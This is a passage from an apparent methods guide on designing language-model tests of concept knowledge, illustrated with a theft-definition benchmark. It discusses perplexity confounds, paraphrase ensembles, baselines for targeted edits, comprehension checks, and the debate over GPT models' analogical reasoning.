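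Surprisal is also an imperfect guide to how novel people think a phrase is. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, used novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words in context, including examples as unusual as "The arrested water shone and danced." A word's rarity in general English correlated with its novelty rating at 0.66. Surprisal from the smallest of eight Pythia models correlated with novelty at only 0.45, and the correlation was generally weaker for larger models.

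An early version of the small model did better, with a correlation of 0.62 between surprisal and novelty after 128 training steps. But at that stage surprisal also had a correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the training data, so the model had learned little more than which words are common. Both correlations fell with further training. Momen and Zarrieß followed training only in the smallest model, but across the fully trained models, surprisal also correlated less with word frequency as size increased.

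The scoring model that agrees best with people's sense of novelty may therefore take little account of context. A builder who uses a very small model to save compute will match items largely on vocabulary, which a simple word count could also do. A larger, fully trained model is a better choice, and human ratings are still necessary.

### When the scoring model is not the test model

Many builders can't score stories with the model they are testing. Wang and Shi note that most commercial models don't provide the probabilities their analysis required. The builder then has to use an open model instead and hope that the same stories are improbable for both.

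This is not always true, even for natural sentences. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a log-probability of −32.26 and a sentence about the causes of rust −50.72. ELECTRA, another model in the study by Golan and colleagues, scored them in the opposite order, at −58.26 and −38.54. Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games, so differences in training data may be the reason. Golan and colleagues selected pairs on which the models disagreed, and the models mostly agreed on randomly chosen pairs.

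Raw perplexities from different models are not directly comparable. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) attributes this to differences in training data and compares scores only among Qwen3 models, which share their data and vocabulary. Tokenization also matters. If two models give a story the same total log-probability of −120 nats, but one divides it into 40 tokens and the other into 48, their average negative log-probabilities per token are 3.0 and 2.5 nats, and their perplexities are about 20 and 12. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens avoids the tokenization problem.

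A test builder who can measure perplexity only on substitute models should use two or three from different developers and keep the pairs whose perplexities are close under every one. These pairs may still differ in perplexity under the closed model, but the matching depends less on the quirks of any one substitute.

### Matching or adjusting

A builder can keep all the stories, including those without a partner, and add perplexity as a covariate, an extra variable in a statistical model of the answers. Wang and Shi did this with yes-or-no logic questions. They took the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and used each question's logical form and perplexity to predict the probability that ten open models assigned to that answer. Their analysis allowed the effect of perplexity to differ between the ten models.

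Higher perplexity went with lower accuracy in every model, but the overall correlation was only −0.09. The questions all came from a few templates and had similar perplexities (9.8 on average for one model, with a standard deviation of 2.5), which makes a strong correlation less likely. Replacing the content with invented words raised the average from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity was still an unreliable predictor of performance. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) also found no clear difference in perplexity between questions that models answered correctly and incorrectly, though it measured the perplexity of the texts containing the relevant facts, not of the questions.

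These weak relationships limit what matching or adjustment can show. If the gap between decorrelated and congruent stories stays the same after either one, perplexity probably isn't the cause. Oddness might still be the cause, since perplexity is an imperfect measure of it.

Covariates have the advantage of letting a builder adjust for several things at once. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) studied sentences that can sound acceptable even though they make no sense. Its analysis included SLOR scores from two language models and people's ratings of a normal version of each sentence.

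The main danger is extrapolation. Suppose the congruent stories lie between 2.5 and 3.2 nats per token and the decorrelated ones between 3.6 and 4.2. The statistical model estimates how accurate answers to congruent stories would be at 4 nats, usually by extending a straight line. If accuracy falls faster above 3.2 nats, the analysis will wrongly attribute the extra errors to the conflict between sign and definition. Matching would reveal the problem, because no decorrelated story could be paired with a congruent one of similar perplexity.

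Matching is therefore better when the author can still write new stories or has many congruent stories to choose from. It requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship, and readers can inspect the pairs. A covariate is better when the set of items is fixed and too small to drop any, provided that the two groups overlap well. If they overlap only partly, the author can match first and then use the covariate to adjust for the small differences that remain within pairs.

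## Using many paraphrases of each item

A model may answer a question about a story incorrectly because of one clumsy phrase, even if the test builder has carefully screened and matched the items. The builder can check for this by rewording the story several times and asking the same question about every version. Scoring these versions together, as a paraphrase ensemble, prevents any single phrasing from deciding the result.

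Paraphrases also help separate the effect of an edit from the effect of new wording. If a builder removes the burglar's mask from an item and the model changes its answer, the cause may be the missing mask or the different wording. The builder can use paraphrases to measure how often the model's answers change when only the wording does, and compare that rate with the rate after the targeted edit.

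### Writing and checking the paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions using a procedure that a concept test could copy. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, changing the sentence structure in some and the tone in others. The researchers dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

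Each paraphrase in a concept test also has to keep the correct answer the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a rewording as harmless if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. In the story about Dana's monitor, "carried the monitor out to her car" can become "took the monitor down to her car". But "had asked her to leave it behind" can't become "had expected her to leave it behind", because an expectation is weaker than a request. Nor can "kept it" become "stole it", because that gives away the answer.

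Writing every paraphrase from the original is safer than writing each from the previous paraphrase, because repeated rewriting can fall into the cycles that *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Using a second paraphrasing model shows whether the results depend on the first one's style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which rewords the answer options of multiple-choice questions, repeated part of its analysis with two other paraphrasing models and found the same pattern.

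Some items may be hard to paraphrase. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used Qwen3 14B to write versions of its prompts. The model wrote 2,128 of the 2,131 versions but repeatedly failed on two questions, which the researchers reworded using a fixed rule. In a theft test, such failures may be most common among the strangest stories, so the builder should count them separately for each cell.

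### Errors that depend on the wording

Suppose a model answers 100 decorrelated theft stories in ten wordings each, with these invented results:

| Stories | Average accuracy over ten wordings | Wrong answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 97% | 21 |
| 12 | 50% | 60 |
| 18 | 4% | 173 |

The overall error rate is 25.4%. The first two groups account for 8.1 points. Those errors depend on the wording, because the model gets the same stories right in other versions. The remaining 17.3 points come from 18 stories that the model gets wrong in nearly every wording. With only one wording per story, the builder would have seen about 25 errors and could not have told which ones depended on the wording.

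The 12 stories in the middle need another check, because a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" also averages 50%. The builder can ask about the same wording ten times. If the answers still vary, some of the inconsistency comes from random sampling rather than the wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separately estimates how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly.

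Romanou and colleagues use a similar formula to divide the variation between items and wordings. If pᵢ is a model's accuracy on item i across all its wordings, then

total variance = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the variance between items and the second is the variance within them. If we assume that every story in the theft example has its group's average accuracy, the total variance of 0.189 is made up of 0.132 between stories and 0.057, or about 30%, within them. That 30% includes any randomness in the model's sampling, so it is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

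Average accuracy can stay stable under paraphrasing even when results on individual items change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points after paraphrasing. One small Qwen model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when they took the majority result across all wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The effects of different kinds of paraphrase can also cancel out. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on a test of social bias by only 0.12% overall, but a formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

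Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, as an estimate of what it knows but can't reliably retrieve. That measure doesn't suit a yes-or-no test, because someone who flips a coin for each of ten wordings has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once. The share that a model gets right in every wording can understate what it knows. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each wording will get all ten right for only 74% of stories. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that each added paraphrase reduced the share of questions that models answered consistently. Scores of this kind are only comparable between tests with the same number of wordings.

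### How many wordings to use

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) give a method for choosing the number of wordings. The tester runs a cheap model on about 100 rewordings of the whole test, then finds the smallest number of rewordings that would usually have given nearly the same mean and variance in scores as the full set. They suggest a margin of 0.01 and a 90% chance of staying within it. The number differed between models and datasets, but the number found with a small Llama model was a safe upper estimate for a larger one.

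If the aim is a precise average, new stories are worth more than new wordings. When every story has its own paraphrases,

variance of the average score = (between-item variance) / N + (within-item variance) / (N × K)

where N is the number of stories and K is the number of wordings of each. With the figures from the theft example, 100 stories in one wording each give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Ten wordings each reduce it only to 3.7, whereas 1,000 different stories in one wording each would reduce it to 1.4. Believable decorrelated stories are scarce, though, and ten wordings show which errors persist, which a larger set of single wordings can't do.

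*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the error from an instruction shared by all the stories shrinks as more instructions are tried, but not as more items are added. If "Is this theft?" is a misleading question, asking it about a thousand stories won't average out the problem. The builder should therefore try several versions of both the question and the stories.

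Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half the variation in most open models' results to changes in the prompt, but they measured variation in single answers rather than in an average, and their changes included typos and stray punctuation. Paraphrases alone usually did little harm. Even the worst of three kinds lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points and most open models' scores by about a point or less, although GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7.

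Rigid scoring can make wording seem more important than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested models with 12 versions of the instructions. Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across the versions when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, but only half a point when another model judged its written answers. Human annotators who checked a sample of answers from six tests found the same result under all 12 versions for 73% of the questions. Wording still affected the rest, but much less than the automatic scores had suggested. Scoring for a theft test therefore has to count "That would be stealing" as a "yes", so that a change in phrasing isn't recorded as a change in judgement.

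### Comparing a targeted edit with rewording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that the results of a targeted edit can be misleading without a baseline. They took 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding questions where gender was clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered words and measured how often a model's diagnosis changed (the flip rate). For a model with 8 billion parameters, the flip rate was 14.9% after the gender swap and 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would look like sensitivity to gender.

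A model with 70 billion parameters had flip rates of 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrasing. This difference was significant (p = 0.038), so gender apparently had some effect, but the gap was only 1.4 percentage points.

The baseline paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 other patient descriptions at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B three yes-or-no questions about treatment. As more tokens changed, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. It stayed flat on the third, to which the model nearly always answered "yes".

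They therefore matched the size of the two edits for each description. They divided the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions in the targeted edit by the number of tokens in the original, then gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that figure. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one below the target. In one description, swapping the patient's gender changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

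Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They used its 100 patient descriptions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language. Combining these edits with three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

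Matching worked least well for extensive edits. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within half a point of the target, and the other paraphrases all changed too little. This makes the colourful-language result slightly less certain, though half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. The gender results are more certain because 98% of their paraphrases were within the margin.

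Yang and colleagues also compared each edit's effect with the variation from repeatedly asking a model the same question. The effect exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference. Still, repeatedly sampling one prompt can't show how a model reacts to different wording.

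### Controls and measures of change

A baseline that hides almost every effect could be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures found no significant effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

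The choice of measure also matters. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't change and the flip rate misses the shift. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities directly:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k))

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit, and M(k) is their average. JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects much better than the flip rate did, and the tests rarely gave false positives.

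JSD doesn't show the direction of a change, so Yang and colleagues also used regression. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, where they expected models to associate men with being professors and women with being nurses. They used 4,472 biographies and measured the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". The regression was

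change in log-odds = β × d + error

where d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and the change is relative to the paraphrased version. For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.49. Making the person female therefore reduced the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. The flip rate was only 0.7 points above the baseline, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of this size didn't change its answer. In a smaller sample of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant, but the regression and JSD still detected the effect.

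They also re-examined DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a request, and found that none of 14 demographic changes moved the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did. Yet describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model. The tests compared only the size of the changes, so they don't rule out a directional effect. A demographic edit might push the answers consistently one way, while paraphrases cause equally large changes that go both ways and largely cancel out.

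### Testing whether the mask matters

The same method can test a usual sign of theft. The builder starts with burglary stories in which a man wears a mask. For each story, the builder writes one edited version without the mask and several paraphrases that keep the word "mask". All versions still describe a theft. The paraphrases should change about as many tokens as the edit does. If they replace "mask" with "scarf", the baseline will include part of the effect the builder wants to measure.

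A model that relies on masks should become less confident that the maskless story is a theft, so the direction is known in advance. For each story, the builder calculates

D = (change in log-odds of "theft" without the mask) − (average change across the paraphrases)

Suppose a model gives "theft" a probability of 0.98 for the original burglary, 0.95 for the version without the mask and 0.975 for a paraphrase. The log-odds fall by about 0.95 without the mask and by about 0.23 after paraphrasing, so D is about −0.72. The model answers "theft" every time, but the mask still seems to matter. One story is weak evidence, so the builder should test whether the average D over all the stories is below zero.

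The controls also apply here. For the positive control, the builder asks "Is the man wearing a mask?" about the original and the maskless version, and nearly all the answers should flip. For the negative control, the builder asks the same question after changing the television to a radio.

If a commercial model doesn't provide probabilities, the builder can ask about each version many times and compare how often the model answers "theft", although this costs more and misses small shifts when the model gives the same answer almost every time. Removing the mask may also shorten the story, while a paraphrase may not, so it is worth adding a version with an irrelevant detail deleted, as in the suppression design.

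### What rewording can't fix

Paraphrasing an item doesn't make its content less unusual. All ten versions of the toaster story describe the same bizarre lunch. The 17.3 points of persistent error in the invented example may therefore come from strange content or wrong labels, not from the model failing to know the definition. The builder still needs equally strange congruent stories for comparison, also in ten wordings each.

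Paraphrasing can also introduce the error the builder wants to study. A model asked to reword the toaster story may misread it as a loan and write that the guest "borrowed" the toaster. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested models on sentences that are easy to misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A model was more likely to paraphrase such a sentence correctly when it gave more probability to the right answer to a question about it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

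These mistakes can create a false gap in scores between congruent and decorrelated items. If a paraphraser turns a burglary into a more typical burglary, the correct answer is still "yes". If it turns the toaster theft into a loan, the correct answer becomes "no", but the scoring key still lists "yes". If this happens in 5% of the paraphrases of decorrelated stories, a model that judges every version correctly will score 100% on the congruent stories and 95% on the decorrelated ones.

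Clear instructions may help keep a paraphraser from correcting implausible facts. In one experiment, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn lists of facts into text and told them to treat every fact as true, even if it seemed implausible, and not to correct it. A paraphraser could get the same instruction, along with a list of the facts that every version must keep. A person should still read the deciding sentence in each paraphrase of a decorrelated story, because a model checking the paraphrases may make the same mistake as the one that wrote them.

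Paraphrases can keep the right label and still be easier than the original. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model standardises the wording when it paraphrases, or because models do better on text written by a model. A high average across paraphrases therefore doesn't show that the model can handle awkward human prose. When paraphrases are the baseline for judging a targeted edit, they may affect the model less than an equally harmless human edit would, and so make the targeted edit look more important than it is.

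Paraphrases that change the meaning make the baseline too high. Suppose rewording alone flips 5% of a model's answers, and another 4% flip because the paraphrases make it unclear who owned the television. The baseline is then 9%. If removing the mask also flips 9%, the mask will seem not to matter, even though removing it flipped 4 points more than harmless rewording would have. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to show only that an edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

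## Checking that the model knows the definition and can do the task

In the invented example of 100 theft stories, the model got 18 wrong in nearly every wording. Either it doesn't know what theft is, or it knows but can't handle those stories. To investigate, the test builder can ask the model for the definition of theft or supply one, ask simple questions about what happened in each story, and let the model practise on a few odd stories before the test.

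### Asking for the definition

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model's definition was correct, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples of the concept were genuine, write examples that met set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't qualify.

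The researchers use the term "potemkin", after the sham villages, for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but then fails one of these tasks. They report potemkin rates of 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first rate is double the share of examples the models misjudged, which was about 27.5%. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean chance performance, since a model that guessed would misjudge half the examples. The other two rates are ordinary error rates.

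Mancoridis and colleagues interpret these failures as misunderstanding because of a theory about why exams work for people. Let f\*(x) be the correct verdict on any definition or example x, and f(x) the verdict of a particular person. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every way in which people interpret the concept,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a correct definition as a keystone, because we trust that someone who can define a haiku can also recognise one. By this reasoning, a model that defines a concept correctly but then fails to apply it must be interpreting the concept in a way no person would.

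Under this scheme, however, a single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*. Someone who knows that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can still miscount syllables. The scheme counts such slips as misunderstanding, even when they happen because the items are difficult.

In one of the paper's examples, a Claude model wrote a question in which the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of another person's mother. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when grading it. Checking the answer requires tracing two family lines back four generations, and it is easy to lose count even while knowing exactly what a cousin is.

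A comparison with people would show how hard the items are. If people who could define the concepts also misjudged 20% of the examples, only 7.5 of the models' 27.5 points would need a special explanation. Mancoridis and colleagues address this concern only by showing errors they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the lack of a human baseline. It also disputes the theory, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It calls the doubled rates confusing, but it also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the paper hadn't doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and says people probably wouldn't fail as often.

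Inferring one ability from another also faces a philosophical objection. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that people who can explain a thing can usually reason about it too, and vice versa, so a failure at one is fair evidence about the other. In a language model, they argue, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. The model may answer badly because competing mechanisms overrode a sound procedure, or answer well through mechanisms that don't amount to understanding. On this view, a correct definition of theft is weak evidence of how the model will judge the toaster story, and a wrong verdict on the story doesn't show that the model gave the definition without understanding it.

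In another of the paper's tests, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, about 1.5%. These contradictions are harder to blame on awkward items, because the models wrote the text themselves. But a contradiction may still come from poor execution rather than from not knowing the definition. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

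### A harder definition check, and supplying the definition

A model can recite a common definition because so many texts contain it. Noticing that a definition is slightly wrong is harder. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models altered definitions of technical terms. All the models missed the problem in 69 of these definitions. Of those, 62 had structural alterations, such as the removal of a necessary phrase. One definition described a standby element taking over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary element. In some cases, a model identified the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

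For theft, the builder could ask the model whether "taking another person's property without consent" is a complete definition. The test's definition also requires an intention to keep the property. A model that accepts the shorter version might call it theft when someone borrows a bicycle without asking. The builder should repeat the question with each condition missing in turn, and also include the complete definition so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything.

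The builder can also put the test's definition in the prompt and run the main items again. Suppose accuracy on decorrelated stories rises from 70% to 92%, while accuracy on congruent stories stays at 96%. The model can evidently apply the definition to strange stories when the prompt includes it. It may have lacked the definition before, or used a stricter one. It may also have known the definition but skimmed over the story's clause about permission, which the definition in the prompt now draws attention to. To test that last possibility, the builder can run a third version with only an instruction to read every detail carefully. If that raises accuracy just as much, careless reading was probably the problem.

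If accuracy stays at 70% with the definition supplied, lacking the definition doesn't fully explain the model's errors. The model may be misreading the stories, or relying on the usual signs despite the instructions. Questions about the stories themselves can help distinguish these two explanations.

### Checking that the model understands the setting

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced a check of this kind for tasks with unusual rules. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed an assumption in each. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 generally did much worse on the changed versions, though usually better than chance.

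A model might fail at addition in base 9 because it ignored the instruction and kept using base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question whose answer depends on the changed assumption. For addition, they asked for the next number after a given one. In base 9 the number after 8 is written 10, so a model that answers "9" has not adopted the new rule. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. For upside-down drawings, they also asked for a line along the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom.

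The check and the main task together have four possible outcomes:

| Comprehension check | Main task | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| passed | passed | The model can do the task in the unusual setting. |
| failed | failed | The model may not have taken in the setting, so its failure says little about the ability under test. |
| passed | failed | The model took in the setting but lacks the ability, or stumbled over something the check didn't cover. |
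| failed | passed | The check is probably faulty or harder than intended. |

GPT-4 usually passed the check but still did worse on the changed task. Wu and colleagues conclude that its general ability to solve these tasks was limited. The check can't fully establish this because they deliberately made it easier than the task. Naming the next number takes one step, but adding two numbers takes several, and a model can make a mistake in any of them when the base is unfamiliar. They also acknowledge that some changed tasks may be harder for anyone. For example, a musician who knows a melody in one key may have to recall it in that key before transposing it.

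Familiarity with the base clearly mattered, because all four models were better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The long debate over analogies shows how much conclusions about a model's ability depend on the choice of check. A typical problem asks what i j k l should change to if a b c d changes to a b c e, and most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most problems of this kind, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated several of their experiments with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the effects reported for digit puzzles.

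Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. They rewrote the original problems with an alphabet in random order, beginning x y l k w, and widened the steps from one letter to two. The 121 students they tested did about as well as on the original problems, but GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six problem types. Its accuracy held up only when it had to delete a repeated letter or sort the letters it was given, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

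Hodel and West argue that GPT-3's success on those two types shows it could process a shuffled alphabet. They also tested GPT-3 with the new alphabet but the original step size, and with the new instructions but the normal alphabet. In all but one case it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, which is a low bar because a model could lose up to 70% of its accuracy and still meet it.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, changed the alphabet by degrees, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of ten symbols. They tested 136 people and three GPT models. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% of the problems right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as more letters moved and worst with symbols.

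They checked comprehension by asking the models for the letter just before or after a given one. GPT-4 found the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time in every kind of alphabet, so it could read the new order. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When two letters were swapped and the question involved one of them, it found the previous letter only 49% of the time.

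The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, replied in a 2024 preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the shuffled alphabet, which requires exact counting, a known weakness of language models. GPT-4 might understand analogies but fail because it couldn't count. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It did about as well as a group of 196 people on problems with a fully shuffled alphabet, and it used code without being told to.

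The detailed results support the counting explanation for some problems but not others. The version with code solved 70 of 120 problems, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way because there were so few problems. It solved 19 of the 20 "successor" problems, in which the last letter moves forward. It got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a two-letter step, and it used code to measure the step only on the one it got right. But it solved none of the 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, and only 6 of the 20 sorting problems. Many of those answers followed another rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting. Webb and colleagues also tried a new shuffled alphabet and got nearly identical results, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

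### The reply to the counting explanation

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They pointed out that a solver needs only to understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the alphabet shown, without working out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. The code also turned each problem into an ordinary number sequence, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9, so they weren't surprised that GPT-4 could finish it.

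They also had new evidence that didn't involve counting letters. One task was to find the pattern in a three-by-three grid of digits and fill in the missing one. The gap had always been in the bottom right corner. Moving it elsewhere cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% with the original position and 77% with the others (301 people took part). GPT-4 could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected accuracy for GPT-4 or people, so not every unfamiliar change caused errors.

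In another task, 245 people and GPT-4 chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was always right when the correct story came first, but only 72% of the time when it came second. People scored 78% in both cases. Paraphrasing the correct story lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points and people's by 8, but with only 18 sets of stories, the difference between those drops may be due to chance.

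Some of the results favour the models. On more complicated letter problems, which might also reverse the order or insert distracting letters, people averaged only 26% to 36% and GPT-4 20% to 27%. Changing the alphabet made less difference there because neither did well to begin with. When people do this badly, comparing a model with them can't show whether its failures are unusual.

The journal version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), added a control for access to code. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without access and 22.5% with access but told not to use it, so the improvement came from running code. Reasoning step by step without code helped less. GPT-4 also identified the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the distances were never more than two places. Webb and colleagues defend turning letters into numbers on the grounds that people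 also solve strange problems by restating them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to.

The two sides checked different steps of the problem. A model has to recognise how the letters in the example are related, then apply the same relation to new letters. The question about distances tests the first step, and Lewis and Mitchell's check, which asks for the next or previous letter, tests the second. GPT-4 passed one check and failed the other, though the two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. Webb and colleagues regard measuring the distance as only an aid to the analogy, while Lewis and Mitchell set out to test whether a model grasps what "next" means in a new alphabet. More accuracy figures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the test should measure.

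Counting is not a complete explanation. The symbol alphabets had only ten members, so they needed less counting than the full alphabet, yet GPT-4 did worst on them despite perfect scores on the comprehension check. That result comes from just 40 problems, and Webb and colleagues didn't try code on those problems. Code may also have helped with more than counting, because it replaced an unfamiliar sequence with a familiar one.

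All these models are old. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) used Lewis and Mitchell's prompts with Llama-3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and again found that accuracy fell as the alphabet differed more from the normal one. Models in late 2026 routinely reason at length and run code, so none of these scores is a good guide to how they would do, but researchers still have to choose the right check.

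### Checking comprehension of a theft story

A theft test needs questions about the facts that decide the answer. For the toaster story, the builder could ask who owned the toaster, whether anyone had said the guest could take it, and whether she kept it. The questions should not mention theft. The builder should ask them in a separate conversation, because a question about permission would draw attention to the clause the model might otherwise overlook.

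A model needs all three facts, so the builder should count a story as understood only if the model gets all three right. Suppose a model understands 80 of 100 decorrelated stories and judges 72 of those correctly, along with 6 of the other 20. Its accuracy is 78% overall but 90% on the stories it understood. The builder should calculate the same figure for the congruent stories, since the stories a model understands may also be easier in other ways.

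Passing the check makes a simple misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model may still have failed to use the fact when it gave its verdict. Answering a direct question about permission is easier than noticing, without help, that permission matters. Similarly, in the alphabet dispute, GPT-4 could name the next letter but often didn't recognise that "next" was the relevant relation.

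Some aids help too much. The builder could give the model a summary saying that the hosts owned the toaster, nobody gave permission and the guest kept it. This would remove the difficulty of reading the story, but it would also remove the misleading signs, which are the lunch party and the cheerful wave. The summary would nearly restate the definition. A correct answer would show that the model can apply the definition to a list of facts, but not that it can do so when the signs are misleading.

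### Asking the model for its reasons

Builders can also ask the model for the rule behind each answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each involve a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers scored both the final grid and the rule the model gave for it.

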